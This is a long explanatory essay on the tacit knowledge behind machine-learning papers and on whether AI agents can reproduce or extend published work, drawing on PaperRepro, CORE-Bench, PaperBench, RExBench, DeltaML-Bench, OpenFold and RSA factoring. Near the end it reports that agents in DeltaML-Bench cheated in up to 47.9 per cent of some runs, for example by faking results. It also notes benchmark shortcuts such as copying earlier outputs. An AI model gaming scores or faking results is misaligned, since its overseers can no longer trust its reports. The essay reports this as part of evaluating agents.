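The fourth row refers to another episode at Hugging Face, in which the loss curve looked noisier after the team replaced the part of its program that loads data. This reminded the engineers of a shuffling bug from years before, and they correctly suspected the same problem. *What Papers Don't Tell You* calls this kind of experienced eye somatic knowledge. But the engineers could put the connection into words afterwards, so anybody can now use it. Yu and colleagues likewise write down the signs they watch, including the length of the answers and the variety of the model's word choices. They found that a slow rise in variety was a good sign and that very high variety often meant gibberish.

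The advice about Marin's spikes is a better candidate for collective knowledge. The team could get the advice only because they belonged to a community of people who train models, and they then had to decide whom to believe. But the experts disagreed, so the community may not have had an answer to pass on.

### Could the teams simply have written it all down?

There is a good case that these things are merely unwritten and that better documentation would solve the problem. Outsiders wrote the list of 37 details, and developers who matched the official PPO code got similar scores. Stable training also seems to have become more of a standard procedure. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models, the largest with 400 billion parameters, that finished training without a loss spike. But the report also introduces a new technique, and successful runs are weak evidence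 about how much experience the team needed.

The OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases with their data and training code, show what thorough sharing can do. The Marin team copied the dimensions of OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model and beat its average score on a set of tests, 65.2 to 63.2. Ai2's next release did better than Marin's, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). But both teams were already experienced, so these results are weak evidence of what a newcomer could do with the same files.

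Researchers can only document what they already know. If OpenAI did not know in 2017 how important PPO's additions were, it could not have explained this, and other researchers took three years to measure their effect. Hugging Face could not have documented the shared seed before finding it. Its engineers had trained several models by then, and they write that every run still surprises them in a new way. Documentation can make known faults easy to fix, but a team at the frontier mostly needs help with faults that are new.

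A full record is also hard to use. According to its introduction, the playbook is too long to read in one sitting. A reader who doesn't yet know what matters will struggle to find the useful parts, much as visitors to the laser laboratories did not know what to ask. Tunstall, in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, thinks most of the decisions that really mattered are left out of the final paper. If so, more pages will help only if someone also picks out those decisions.

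QK-Norm is the hardest case for the sceptic, because the OLMo team and Google DeepMind had already reported that it made training more stable. In the informal account, Marin's team admits that they "knew QK Norm was a good idea" but thought they didn't need it. They had some grounds for this, since their own 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both been stable without it.

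The published evidence was also ambiguous. Raschka, in *QK-Norm*, notes that OLMo 2's developers moved another component at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from QK-Norm. A sceptic can fairly answer that Marin lacked an experiment showing when a model needs QK-Norm, and that such an experiment would be easy to write up. But until someone runs it, each team has to judge whether a general warning applies to its own model.

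The sceptic is mostly right about choices and about reasons that the team already knows, but the sceptic's argument is weaker for judgment. Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. It cites the teams behind Qwen and DeepSeek but gives no measurements. Researchers could test whether documents are enough by planting a fault in a training run and giving newcomers the playbooks and logbooks. If they are enough, the newcomers should find the fault about as quickly as people who have trained several models. None of these teams tried this test.

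## Can AI agents work out for themselves what was left out?

AI agents can now recover many of the choices that a paper leaves out. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, running code and reacting to the results. Agents do best when they can copy from the code of related papers and know the number they are trying to reproduce. It is less clear whether they can acquire the judgment that experts pick up from one another, and Harry Collins argues that language models lack it.

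### Tacit knowledge as what an agent cannot settle

*What Papers Don't Tell You*, from March 2026, describes PaperRepro, a system that reimplements machine-learning papers. The paper also turns Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge into a formal definition.

Rebuilding a program takes many decisions, such as how to scale the data or when to stop training. Let φ be one of these decisions, and write R ⊢ φ if a particular agent can settle φ correctly with the resources R. There are four levels of resources, each including the one before.

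| Level | What the agent has |
|---|---|
| R0 | The paper |
| R1 | Also the papers it cites, with their code |
| R2 | Also feedback from running its own attempt, such as error messages, training logs and scores |
| R3 | Also a wider set of papers that share the same practices, with their code and feedback from running it |

A decision is tacit if the agent cannot settle it from the paper but can with everything else:

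R0 ⊬ φ and R3 ⊢ φ

Tacit knowledge is relational if the agent first succeeds at R1, somatic if at R2, and collective if at R3. Suppose a paper on recommending films does not say what its program does with people who have rated only one film. If a cited paper's program drops them and the new paper's program does too, the decision is relational. If the agent learns that it must drop them only after its scores come out wrong, the decision is somatic. If it has to look through dozens of similar programs to learn that nearly everyone drops them, the decision is collective.

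The definition refers to a particular agent, so what counts as tacit depends on who receives the paper. An agent that already knows the convention about film ratings can settle the decision at R0, so for that agent nothing is missing. The definition meets Zwart's demand that anyone who calls knowledge tacit say for whom it is tacit. A better model can therefore shrink the tacit part of a paper even if the text stays the same.

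The definition leaves out anything that an agent can't settle even at R3. A one-off choice that no other team shares would not count as tacit, and neither would expertise that has left no trace in code. The definition is therefore narrower than what Collins meant by tacit knowledge.

PaperRepro's learning at R2 is "somatic" only in name, because the agent learns by trial and error rather than bodily practice, and each lesson becomes a change to a program that anyone can read. This is closer to finding out that banister rail works in a laser than to learning a physical skill.

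### How PaperRepro rebuilds a paper

PaperRepro starts with the target paper's references that have public code. Five language-model reviewers rank them by how much their code would help. The system then keeps the few with the best average rank, after penalizing papers on which the reviewers disagree. Keeping two papers worked best for the hardest tasks and four for easier ones.

PaperRepro then compares the target with each of these papers, one component at a time, and decides whether to copy a component, adapt it or write it from scratch. One recommendation method needed a graph that links similar items, and two cited papers, FREEDOM and LATTICE, offered different versions. FREEDOM's code could be reused unchanged, while LATTICE's needed editing. PaperRepro gave FREEDOM a relevance weight of 0.45 plus a bonus of 0.15 for direct reuse, and gave LATTICE 0.37, so it chose FREEDOM. The official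 code also used FREEDOM's version. Across the recommendation tasks, PaperRepro copied or adapted about 72 per cent of the code in its first drafts.

Next it runs the draft, reads the errors, logs and scores, and edits the program. It repeats this until the result is close enough to the target or the budget runs out.

The last source of help is a list of conventions that the system compiled beforehand by practising on 191 older papers. It grouped papers with similar programs, tried to rebuild them, and recorded a practice if it recurred in about half of a group and improved results on 30 further papers. The first entries were basic engineering rules. Later ones included training tricks and then broader advice on method. The list also helped language models that had not taken part in compiling it.

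### How close it came

The researchers tested PaperRepro on 40 papers that they dated to 2025 or later. They measured how far the rebuilt program's performance was from that of the official code:

gap = |official score − rebuilt score| / the larger of the two × 100%

If the official program scores 0.80 and the rebuilt one 0.72, the gap is 10 per cent. Doing better than the official program also counts as a gap, and code that does not run has a gap of 100 per cent. Every system used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5.

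| System | Average gap |
|---|---|
| PaperRepro | 10.04% |
| AutoReproduce | 34.72% |
| DeepCode | 53.3% |
| Paper2Code | 57.9% |
| OpenHands | 66.0% |
| ReAct | 79.6% |

PaperRepro beat its best rival by 24.68 percentage points. AutoReproduce also retrieves code from cited papers, so access to that code can't fully explain the lead. PaperRepro's gap was below 10 per cent on seven of the ten kinds of task. It did worst at detecting anomalies in time series, where the gap was about 25 per cent.

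To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured the gap in two of the three fields.

| Part removed | Recommendation | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Comparison of components | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| List of conventions | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| Selection of the most relevant cited papers | 44.33% | 47.66% |
| Feedback from running the code | 49.55% | 52.33% |

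Removing execution feedback did the most harm, but the table doesn't measure how much of each kind of knowledge the papers lacked. In recommendation, the four losses add up to about 109 points, which is more than the whole scale, so the parts must depend on one another. An agent without feedback also can't repair a crash, and every crash counts as a gap of 100 per cent, so some of the harm may come from ordinary bugs.

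Removing the comparison of components did the least harm, although that step is supposed to recover relational knowledge, the kind whose absence delayed the laser builders. The other parts most likely made up for it. An agent that can rerun its program in minutes can learn by trial and error much of what it would have learned from a related program, while the same process would have taken the laser builders months.

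Without its list of conventions, PaperRepro would have done slightly worse than AutoReproduce, which had average gaps of about 33 and 36 per cent in the same two fields. The list therefore mattered more than its place in the table suggests. PaperRepro's lead depends on having practised on many papers from the same fields, which is possible only where many teams have released code for similar problems. Releasing code in such a field also makes other people's papers easier to rebuild.

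### Knowing the answer in advance

In PaperRepro, the repair step receives both the published results and the agent's own, and the loop uses the difference between them to decide when to stop. Competing systems could also read the published results in the paper, but PaperRepro uses them in every round. An agent that keeps editing until the results match may end up with a different method that happens to score the same.

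Some evidence suggests this did not happen often. Specialists who read the programs gave PaperRepro's an average of 8.49 out of 10 for faithfulness to the method, correct settings and completeness, compared with 6.23 for AutoReproduce's. But agents would not have a known target to help them in an extension, where nobody has published the answer.

A smaller concern is that at least three of the test papers had already appeared as preprints in 2024, so the language model may have been trained on them, although that would have helped the rival systems too. Another is that two of the ten tasks in the results, both in graph learning, are missing from the paper's list of test papers, which has two others instead.

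### With the code, without it, and in between

Three benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring) differ in how much they give the agent. *CORE-Bench* supplies the code and data. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) withholds the code. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) supplies a working program, and the agent must reproduce the next improvement that people made to it.

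| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What the score measures | Best first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | Code, data and readme file | Share of papers for which the agent answers every question about the output | 21% |
| Speedrunning benchmark | The previous program, with or without hints | Share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers | Under 20% without hints, about 46% with them |
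| PaperBench | The paper and clarifications from its authors | Weighted share of the steps and results that the agent gets right | 21.0% |

#### CORE-Bench

The hardest level of CORE-Bench tests reproduction rather than reimplementation. The agent has to install the right libraries, work out which command to run, and find the requested results in the output. The 21 per cent figure dates from September 2024. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 one agent had solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several others had each missed only one.

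Of the original 45 tasks, 15 had errors, such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 allowed shortcuts. For example, an agent could sometimes copy a result from a file left by an earlier run. Nadgir and colleagues found these problems by examining the logs of strong agents, since weaker ones had seldom got far enough to run into them.

A perfect score does not mean that agents can reproduce every paper that comes with code. All the tasks come from CodeOcean, a platform that stores programs together with their computing environments, and the benchmark's developers kept only programs that they had managed to run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a clear bias towards projects that are already reproducible. The programs also had to finish within 45 minutes. In the software-engineering test described earlier, by contrast, only 14 of 100 released packages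 gave the published results.

When a program broke, attempts in which agents found the cause and fixed it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for attempts in which they gave up on the original program and rewrote it. The difference was about the same among the 26 papers for which agents tried both, which suggests that it didn't arise just because agents rewrote more often in harder cases.

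In one task, an agent could not install a library that a drug-sensitivity analysis needed, so it wrote its own version of the analysis, prepared the data differently, and got the wrong number. Another agent had similar trouble with a library, but it wrote a small substitute for the one piece the program needed and ran the original analysis, which gave the right answer. The original code contained decisions about the data that the first agent could not have guessed.

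Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether agents help people. Five members of the team tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, half of them with an agent. Sessions without an agent lasted about 2.1 times as long, and five of those sessions reached the three-hour limit unfinished. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person had started it. The sample is small and unusual, because all five researchers had experience of such work, but the effect is large. It was clearest in setting up the computing environment.

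#### The speedrunning benchmark

In the NanoGPT Speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on a fixed machine. Between June 2024 and May 2025 they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, and each record came with its program. Zhao and colleagues gave agents one record's program and asked them to match the next. If the old record is 10 minutes, the next human record 8, and the agent reaches 9, it has recovered

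(10 − 9) / (10 − 8) = 50%

of the speed-up. Some agents also received hints in one or more of three forms: pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), a description in prose, or a short imitation of a research paper.

The form of the hint made a large difference. OpenAI's o3-mini model recovered 40 to 43 per cent with pseudocode, depending on how the agent searched for solutions, but only 12 to 25 per cent with the imitation paper. This fits the long-standing complaint that papers are poor instructions. But DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, perhaps because it produced broken code when it tried to follow the hint. Both models they tested also did slightly worse when the researchers added documentation for a software feature that may have been too recent for the models to know.

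These results cast doubt on the assumption in PaperRepro's definition that extra resources never stop an agent from settling a decision it could settle before. Agents sometimes do worse when they have more to read.

Errors also accumulated in one test, where o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own earlier program instead of the human one. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. All of these figures are for models from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

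#### PaperBench

PaperBench tests whether AI agents can fully reimplement 20 papers that reviewers selected for special presentation at a major machine-learning conference in 2024. An agent may search the internet but not look at the authors' code. Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper to break its replication into small requirements, 8,316 in all, and to weight them by importance. For each requirement, a language model judges whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match.

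Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the main test, scored 21.0 per cent. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts. OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6 per cent on the same three papers. It was ahead at first but barely improved after the first hour.

PaperBench only partly tests whether agents can work out missing knowledge, because it gives them clarifications from the original authors that fill some of the gaps in the papers. This is a little like building the laser after telephoning someone who has one. Agents that still fail probably do so more because they lack the skill or persistence to carry out long experiments than because they lack facts about the method.

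Later systems have done better. According to *What Papers Don't Tell You*, DeepCode outscored both commercial agents and human experts on key measures of PaperBench. But DeepCode had an average gap of 53.3 per cent in the PaperRepro test. The results may differ partly because PaperBench gives credit for code that looks right, while the gap depends only on the program's scores when it runs.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a newer and broader benchmark from October with 93 tasks from many disciplines, also shows the difference between partial and complete success. GPT-6-Astra came first with an average of 59 per cent but passed the 90 per cent mark on only 13 tasks. Average scores by field ranged from 34 per cent in one area of radio engineering to 84 per cent in computational materials science. In physics, *PRBench* (2026) found in March that the best agent scored 34 per cent and that no agent completed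 a paper from start to finish. The agents understood the methods much better than they reproduced the data.

### Collins's objection

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that language models depend on what people have written, whereas new science begins mostly in conversation. Experts abandon most ideas in these early conversations, few of which are published. A model can repeat the experts' verdict once it is published, but can't help them reach it.

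Their main example comes from gravitational-wave physics. Collins sent several physicists a paper in which a physics professor argued that the standard detectors, which pass laser light through a vacuum, could not work as their builders claimed. The paper looked respectable, and one physicist called it "professionally done". The physicists still all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it.

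Collins listed eight reasons why the physicists dismissed the paper. The first was his own: their training had taught them what to pay attention to, and this kind of paper wasn't included. The other seven came from their answers. The style seemed off. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and they had not seen him make this argument before. He had few achievements, and the journal and the paper kept citing the same small group of people. The paper was also a typical attack on relativity, and physicists no longer took such attacks seriously.

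Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of this as collective tacit knowledge. A program can look up an author's publications or count how often a journal cites itself, but they argue that somebody must still decide how much self-citation is too much, and they point out that their own paper cites Collins a great deal. A filter that relied on such statistics would also reject every radical idea, because a radical idea starts with almost no support. Physicists sometimes make exceptions for such ideas. They listened to Joseph Weber's claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed, partly because he had earned their respect.

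It isn't obvious that machines should copy experts in judging papers by reputation. Such judgments can be wrong, and one of the physicists mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". But nobody can read every paper, so some judgment of this kind is unavoidable.

#### The goat and the car

Collins and Thorne also report a small experiment based on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host then opens one of the other boxes to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining box. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 language models a version set after an apocalypse. Every model advised switching, and none considered that survivors might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers the researchers counted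 did consider it.

The contrast is less clear than it sounds, because the researchers excluded four of the 14 human replies. Two of those gave an answer without explaining it, and so didn't mention goats. The researchers did not filter the models' replies in a similar way.

They predict that models will solve the puzzle once people have written about it, as happened with an earlier trick version of the problem. They would attribute that success to the change in human writing rather than to better reasoning. That may be right for this puzzle, but they can explain any later success on a published puzzle in the same way, so the theory is hard to test fairly without new puzzles each time.

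They describe a related fault that matters more for rebuilding papers. A model may give the standard answer to a very famous problem even if the question has changed. Asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o gave it a 50 per cent chance of being alive. An agent that fills gaps with common practice could make the same kind of mistake whenever a team departed from it without saying so.

#### How the objection fares against the results

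Much of what agents have achieved fits Collins and Thorne's account. Program code is a form of writing, and PaperRepro draws heavily on other people's code. Collins and Thorne also accept that machines can contribute to what they call hypernormal science, in which experts agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Machine-learning tasks with standard datasets and agreed ways of scoring results are at least close to hypernormal science.

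PaperRepro's success with "collective" knowledge does not refute them either, because Collins uses the word differently. PaperRepro compiles a written list of habits that recur in programs, while Collins means the ability to decide what is worth taking seriously in a case that no list covers.

Execution feedback is a bigger problem for Collins and Thorne's argument, because an agent that runs a program can learn something that nobody has written down. In one CORE-Bench task, a program crashed because the name of its folder exceeded a 108-character limit. Several agents found the cause and changed one setting to avoid the crash. PaperRepro also depended on this kind of feedback more than on any of its other parts. Collins and Thorne tested models that answered questions in a chat, and their claim that such models fail as soon as a question is new does not easily extend to agents that can experiment.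 These examples do not show whether agents can also choose good experiments or invent methods.

The objection is stronger for judging results. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were in their answers. The agents were right 93 per cent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 per cent, and none was better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The agents reported lower confidence when more of their commands had failed, although failed commands did not predict a wrong answer.

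The REPRO-Bench benchmark tests something closer to expert judgment. Agents rate, on a scale of one to four, how well the main findings of social science papers reproduce, and some of the papers do not hold up. *PaperRepro* (2026), which describes an unrelated system of the same name, reports that this system gave the right rating for 51 per cent of 112 papers in a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. CORE-Agent was right for 23 per cent, and guessing would give 25. The same kind of agent, with a newer model, later got a perfect score on the corrected CORE-Bench. The REPRO-Bench scores are from March 2026 and will probably rise, as CORE-Bench scores did, but they suggest that judging whether a finding holds up is harder for agents than running its code.

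None of these results shows whether an agent can decide which papers are worth reproducing, the decision that Collins and Thorne care about most. People had already chosen the papers for every benchmark. Conference reviewers had ranked the papers in PaperBench among the best of their year, and CORE-Bench's developers had checked that each program ran. An agent that had to pick which of a thousand new preprints to rebuild would be in the position of the physicists with the fringe paper. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might soon listen in on an expert community, as Collins did for 45 years. They think it would still lack the general training that physicists get before joining the specialists, which Collins also lacked.

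## Can outsiders do new research with a released pipeline?

Outsiders have done new research with released pipelines, and sometimes much less than a full release. But the best-known successes come from people who already had relevant experience, mostly on problems where a computer could check the answer. This makes it hard to tell how much a release would help anyone else.

Mistakes are harder to notice when extending published work than when reproducing it, because there is no published number to compare against. If someone tries an image classifier's training method on speech recordings and gets only 61 per cent accuracy, the method may not suit speech or they may have made a mistake, and running the program again won't show which.

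### Why a release should help experienced groups most

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Firms gain much of that knowledge by doing their own research, so they can't simply buy it when somebody else makes a useful discovery.

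Part of their argument rests on studies of how individuals learn. In one study, nearly all the students learning the programming language LISP wrote new programs by imitating examples, and their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. A released pipeline also gives outsiders a large example to imitate.

The same release might help two groups unequally. Suppose a new study succeeds only if a group gets the program working, chooses a sensible change to make, and recognises a bad result. The release mainly helps with the first of these.

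| Group | Gets the program working | Chooses a sensible change | Recognises a bad result | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, without the release | 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Experienced, with the release | 95% | 80% | 80% | 61% |
| Newcomers, without the release | 10% | 30% | 30% | 0.9% |
| Newcomers, with the release | 90% | 30% | 30% | 8.1% |

The release raises the experienced group's chance of success by 29 percentage points and the newcomers' by only about 7, although it helps the newcomers far more with the program itself. But the newcomers' chance becomes nine times what it was, while the experienced group's less than doubles. The prediction that experts gain most therefore holds only if gains are measured in percentage points. It also fails for a group so expert that it could have rebuilt the program in a weekend.

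### TensorFlow and the stock market

In November 2015 Google publicly released TensorFlow, its software for building and training neural networks. Every company got the same program at the same time, so the release is a rough test of who benefits.

Rock (2022), in *Engineering value*, used over 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from LinkedIn to estimate how many people with AI skills each firm employed. The study then compared how firms' market values changed around the release. In its simplest form, such a comparison calculates

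effect = change in value of firms with AI skills − change in value of other firms

Subtracting the second change removes anything that moved the whole market, such as a cut in interest rates.

After the release, firms with more AI skills quickly gained value, but firms with a lot of work that machine learning might automate did not. Having a use for the software apparently wasn't enough, and investors rewarded firms that already employed people who understood it, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts.

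Rock, however, puts more weight on another explanation. Free software lets more people learn deep learning, which makes people with that skill easier to hire. This benefits firms whose existing knowledge and systems make these employees especially productive. In this account, the firms gained from a larger supply of talent rather than from being better at learning from the release.

The study is also only indirect evidence about research capability. A share price reflects what investors expect a firm to earn, and growth in AI skills between 2014 and 2017 did not explain differences in firms' productivity over the same years. In addition, TensorFlow was a general tool, whereas a research pipeline includes one team's particular choices.

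### Experiment kits that needed a collaboration

Software engineering researchers tried to share something closer to a whole pipeline through "lab packages", which were kits for repeating an experiment. Basili, Shull and Lanubile wrote guidelines for packages that would contain the materials, the methods and the original team's experiences, so that other groups could repeat a study and then vary it. Such a package goes further than released code because it would also include what the team learned along the way.

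One package was for an experiment on Perspective-Based Reading, a way of finding faults in the documents that specify a program. Each reviewer reads a document from the point of view of someone who will depend on it, such as the program's tester. Another group repeating the experiment has to train participants in the technique and decide which of the faults they report are real.

Brazilian and American researchers began to cooperate on such replications in 1999. In *Replicating software engineering experiments*, Shull and colleagues (2002) describe one in Brazil and conclude that know-how can be difficult to transfer even with a well-specified package, a difficulty they treat as a problem of tacit knowledge. For example, a package may include the slides for a training session but leave a new trainer unsure how much practice the participants need. The collaboration gave the Brazilian group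 somebody to ask, and the packages evolved as both groups learned what was missing.

A better package can probably close part of the gap. *Evaluación del Uso de un Paquete de Laboratorio en una Replicación Experimental*, by Solari, Apa and Vegas, tested a more structured package in a later replication and found it highly complete and usable. But its users were repeating an experiment and did not have to design the next one. Experiments on people are also a hard case for packages, because the trainer is part of the experiment. A program carries out its steps the same way for everyone, so much of what the Brazilian group needed to ask about would not come up with a released pipeline.

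### Three cases with different amounts of code

Developers of three well-known computing projects released very different amounts of material, and outsiders built on all three.

| Project | What its developers released | What outsiders had to build | How long it took | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | A paper, the trained model and the program that runs it | Training code and processed data | About 11 months | Experiments on how the model learns |
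| AlphaEvolve | A description and some of its solutions | The whole search program | About a week for a first version, and months for better results | A slightly better packing of circles, and faster routines for computer systems |
| CADO-NFS | The complete program for factoring numbers | A version for graphics processors | Ten days of computing for the larger record | Two record factorizations |

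#### AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold

AlphaFold 2, developed by DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It won the field's main competition by a wide margin in late 2020. In July 2021 its developers published a paper with a long technical supplement, and released the trained model and the program that makes predictions, but not the program that had trained the model.

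The released pipeline was enough for some new research. AlphaFold 2 was trained on single proteins, but within a week of the release Yoshitaka Moriwaki, a researcher in Tokyo, showed that it could also predict, without retraining, how two proteins fit together if the user joined them with an artificial link.

Studying how AlphaFold 2 learns required training code, which was missing from the release. A group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University wrote its own training program, OpenFold. The group also had to recompute the alignments, which are tables that line up each protein's sequence with related ones from other organisms. About 11 months after the original release, it published a trained model that was roughly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. The group could then run experiments that were impossible with the trained model alone, such as retraining on much less data. Training on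 about 10,000 proteins, under a tenth of the usual number, brought the model surprisingly close to full accuracy. Meta later used parts of OpenFold's code in its own protein model.

AlQuraishi was already a specialist, having designed a neural network for predicting protein structures several years before. With decades of experience in the field, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington could start from even less. It built RoseTTAFold after hearing DeepMind present its method at the competition, without the paper or any code. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but better than everything else in the competition, and it came out on the same day as the AlphaFold 2 paper.

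#### AlphaEvolve and its imitators

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system keeps good versions as starting points for more changes. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) groups it with FunSearch, an earlier system from the same company, because both use the evaluator's feedback to guide their revisions.

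One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of about 2.635, just above the previous best of 2.634.

The company described AlphaEvolve but did not release its code. About a week later Asankhaya Sharma, a software engineer, released an open version called OpenEvolve, which also reached 2.634. That September the Japanese company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which slightly beat AlphaEvolve's packing after trying only about 150 programs. Researchers at Berkeley used OpenEvolve on problems in computer systems and found, among other things, a routine for rebalancing work between graphics processors that ran about five times as fast as the best one they compared it with.

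The missing code mattered less for AlphaEvolve than for AlphaFold 2, because AlphaEvolve's central loop is simple enough to describe in a few sentences and part of FunSearch's code was already public. Outsiders could not have built the language model themselves, but they could pay to use a comparable one. It is less clear how well the imitations match the original in general, since a good score on one packing problem is weak evidence of how they would perform on harder ones.

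#### Factoring RSA numbers

RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only while nobody can split certain very large numbers into their two prime factors. To encourage research, the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers in 1991. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that two of them were factored within 16 days in September 2026. Eric Lu, who works for the AI company Cognition, factored one of 862 bits (binary digits) with the help of the company's agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored one of 896 bits with Claude. The previous record, 829 bits, was set in February 2020.

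The standard method, the general number field sieve, looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the target. A small example shows why this helps:

8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97

For large numbers, the sieve collects a huge set of smaller arithmetic relations and combines them into such a pair of squares. The team behind the earlier records had released its program for this, CADO-NFS, along with a repository of what others needed to repeat its computations.

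Claude's main job was to adapt CADO-NFS to graphics processors, according to a Japanese summary of Weis's announcement by technews (2026), *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*. It also managed the computation, which ran for ten days on up to 2,048 otherwise idle processors and used about 30 processor-years. Factoring Lu's smaller number took an estimated 13.5 processor-years, worth about $400,000. At the same price per processor-year, Weis's computation would have cost nearly $900,000.

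Neither record required new mathematics. Weis stated that the work had not meaningfully sped up the sieve, and technews suspects that Claude supplied tedious glue code more than clever design. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors such records, also attributes them to faster engineering. The records meet the definition of extension because they are new results from someone else's program, but they fall far short of inventing a method.

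Factoring suits AI agents unusually well because the answers are easy to check. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors, and anyone can multiply them. When Lu announced the first record, he gave few details and suggested that he had used only "good old paper and pencil", which Scientific American found dubious. Unlike the physicists who argued over Joseph Weber's detectors, people could accept Lu's result without assessing his competence, because they could check the factors themselves. An agent can also check individual relations as it goes and test a new version of the program on a small number within minutes.

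Lu and Weis were outsiders only in that they had not written CADO-NFS. Both worked for AI companies, and few academic groups could borrow 2,048 graphics processors.

### Agents that extend published code

Benchmarks give a less selective picture than famous successes because they also include failures. They use AI agents as the receivers, so researchers can give the same release to many agents and repeat the attempt.

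| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RExBench | The paper, its code and written instructions for an extension | Matching an expert's unpublished result | 42%, or 62% with hints (Claude 4.5 Opus) |
| DeltaML-Bench | The paper, its code and its data | Improving on the published score | 49.0% (GPT-5) |
| FrontierCS 2 | The code with the paper's main contribution removed | Beating the removed code on every measure | 58% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

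These percentages are not comparable because the tasks and models differ. Newer models have since surpassed the ones that produced the RExBench and DeltaML-Bench scores.

#### RExBench

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains new extensions of 12 published papers, mostly on language models. One of the papers had tested whether a model can learn an invented word from a definition. The extension gave new meanings to existing English words instead, on the theory that the old meanings would interfere. Experts wrote a solution for each extension and kept it private so that no model could have seen it in training. Where results varied from run to run, an AI agent's result had to be within two standard deviations of the expert's average.

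The failures show why extension needs more judgment than reproduction. In one task, two agents misused a software library, and their code fell back on the original paper's method if anything went wrong. The program ran without crashing, but the change it was supposed to test had no effect. Better agents crashed less, so more of their mistakes went unnoticed. With the OpenHands agent framework, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 6 errors that gave the wrong result without stopping the program, while the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet made 24.

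The benchmark also gave hints to some of the agents, which allows a small test of absorptive capacity. One set of hints told agents where to look, such as which file to edit, and a more detailed set added step-by-step instructions. Averaging the results over the 12 tasks gives these success rates for agents that used OpenHands:

| Model | No hints | Where to look | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
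| Claude 4.5 Opus | 42% | 62% | 50% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 37% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 8% | 22% | 13% |
| o1 | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The strongest model gained most from being told where to look, and the two that had solved nothing gained least. Edwards and colleagues conclude that an agent probably needs a certain competence before it can use a hint. But the models in between show no clear trend, and o4-mini gained more than Claude 4 Sonnet. More detail did not always help. On one task, Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded every time when told only where to look, but failed every time when also given step-by-step instructions.

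The scores probably understate what agents could do even at the time, because the researchers did not let them run Python code while they worked. This was a serious handicap, since feedback from running the code was the most important part of PaperRepro, the system for rebuilding papers. But the tasks were too easy in another way, because the instructions were far clearer than what a real student might hear from a supervisor, such as the paper's imagined example, "How about we try X this time?"

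#### Beating the original

Two newer benchmarks let agents test their work and give them more freedom. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) asked agents to improve on the published scores of 48 machine-learning papers. GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4 per cent of runs with an ordinary setup. Its success rate rose to 33.9 per cent in six-hour runs and 49.0 per cent in 12-hour runs with a program that explored many solutions and returned to the promising ones.

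In some ordinary setups, agents also cheated in up to 47.9 per cent of runs, for example by faking a result, while the researchers detected no cheating in the setups that used the search program. An automatic score is therefore useful only if somebody protects it against cheating. To build the benchmark, the researchers started with about 380 papers and kept 48. They discarded any repository that workers could not get running within 15 to 20 minutes, so the agents worked with releases that were unusually easy to run.

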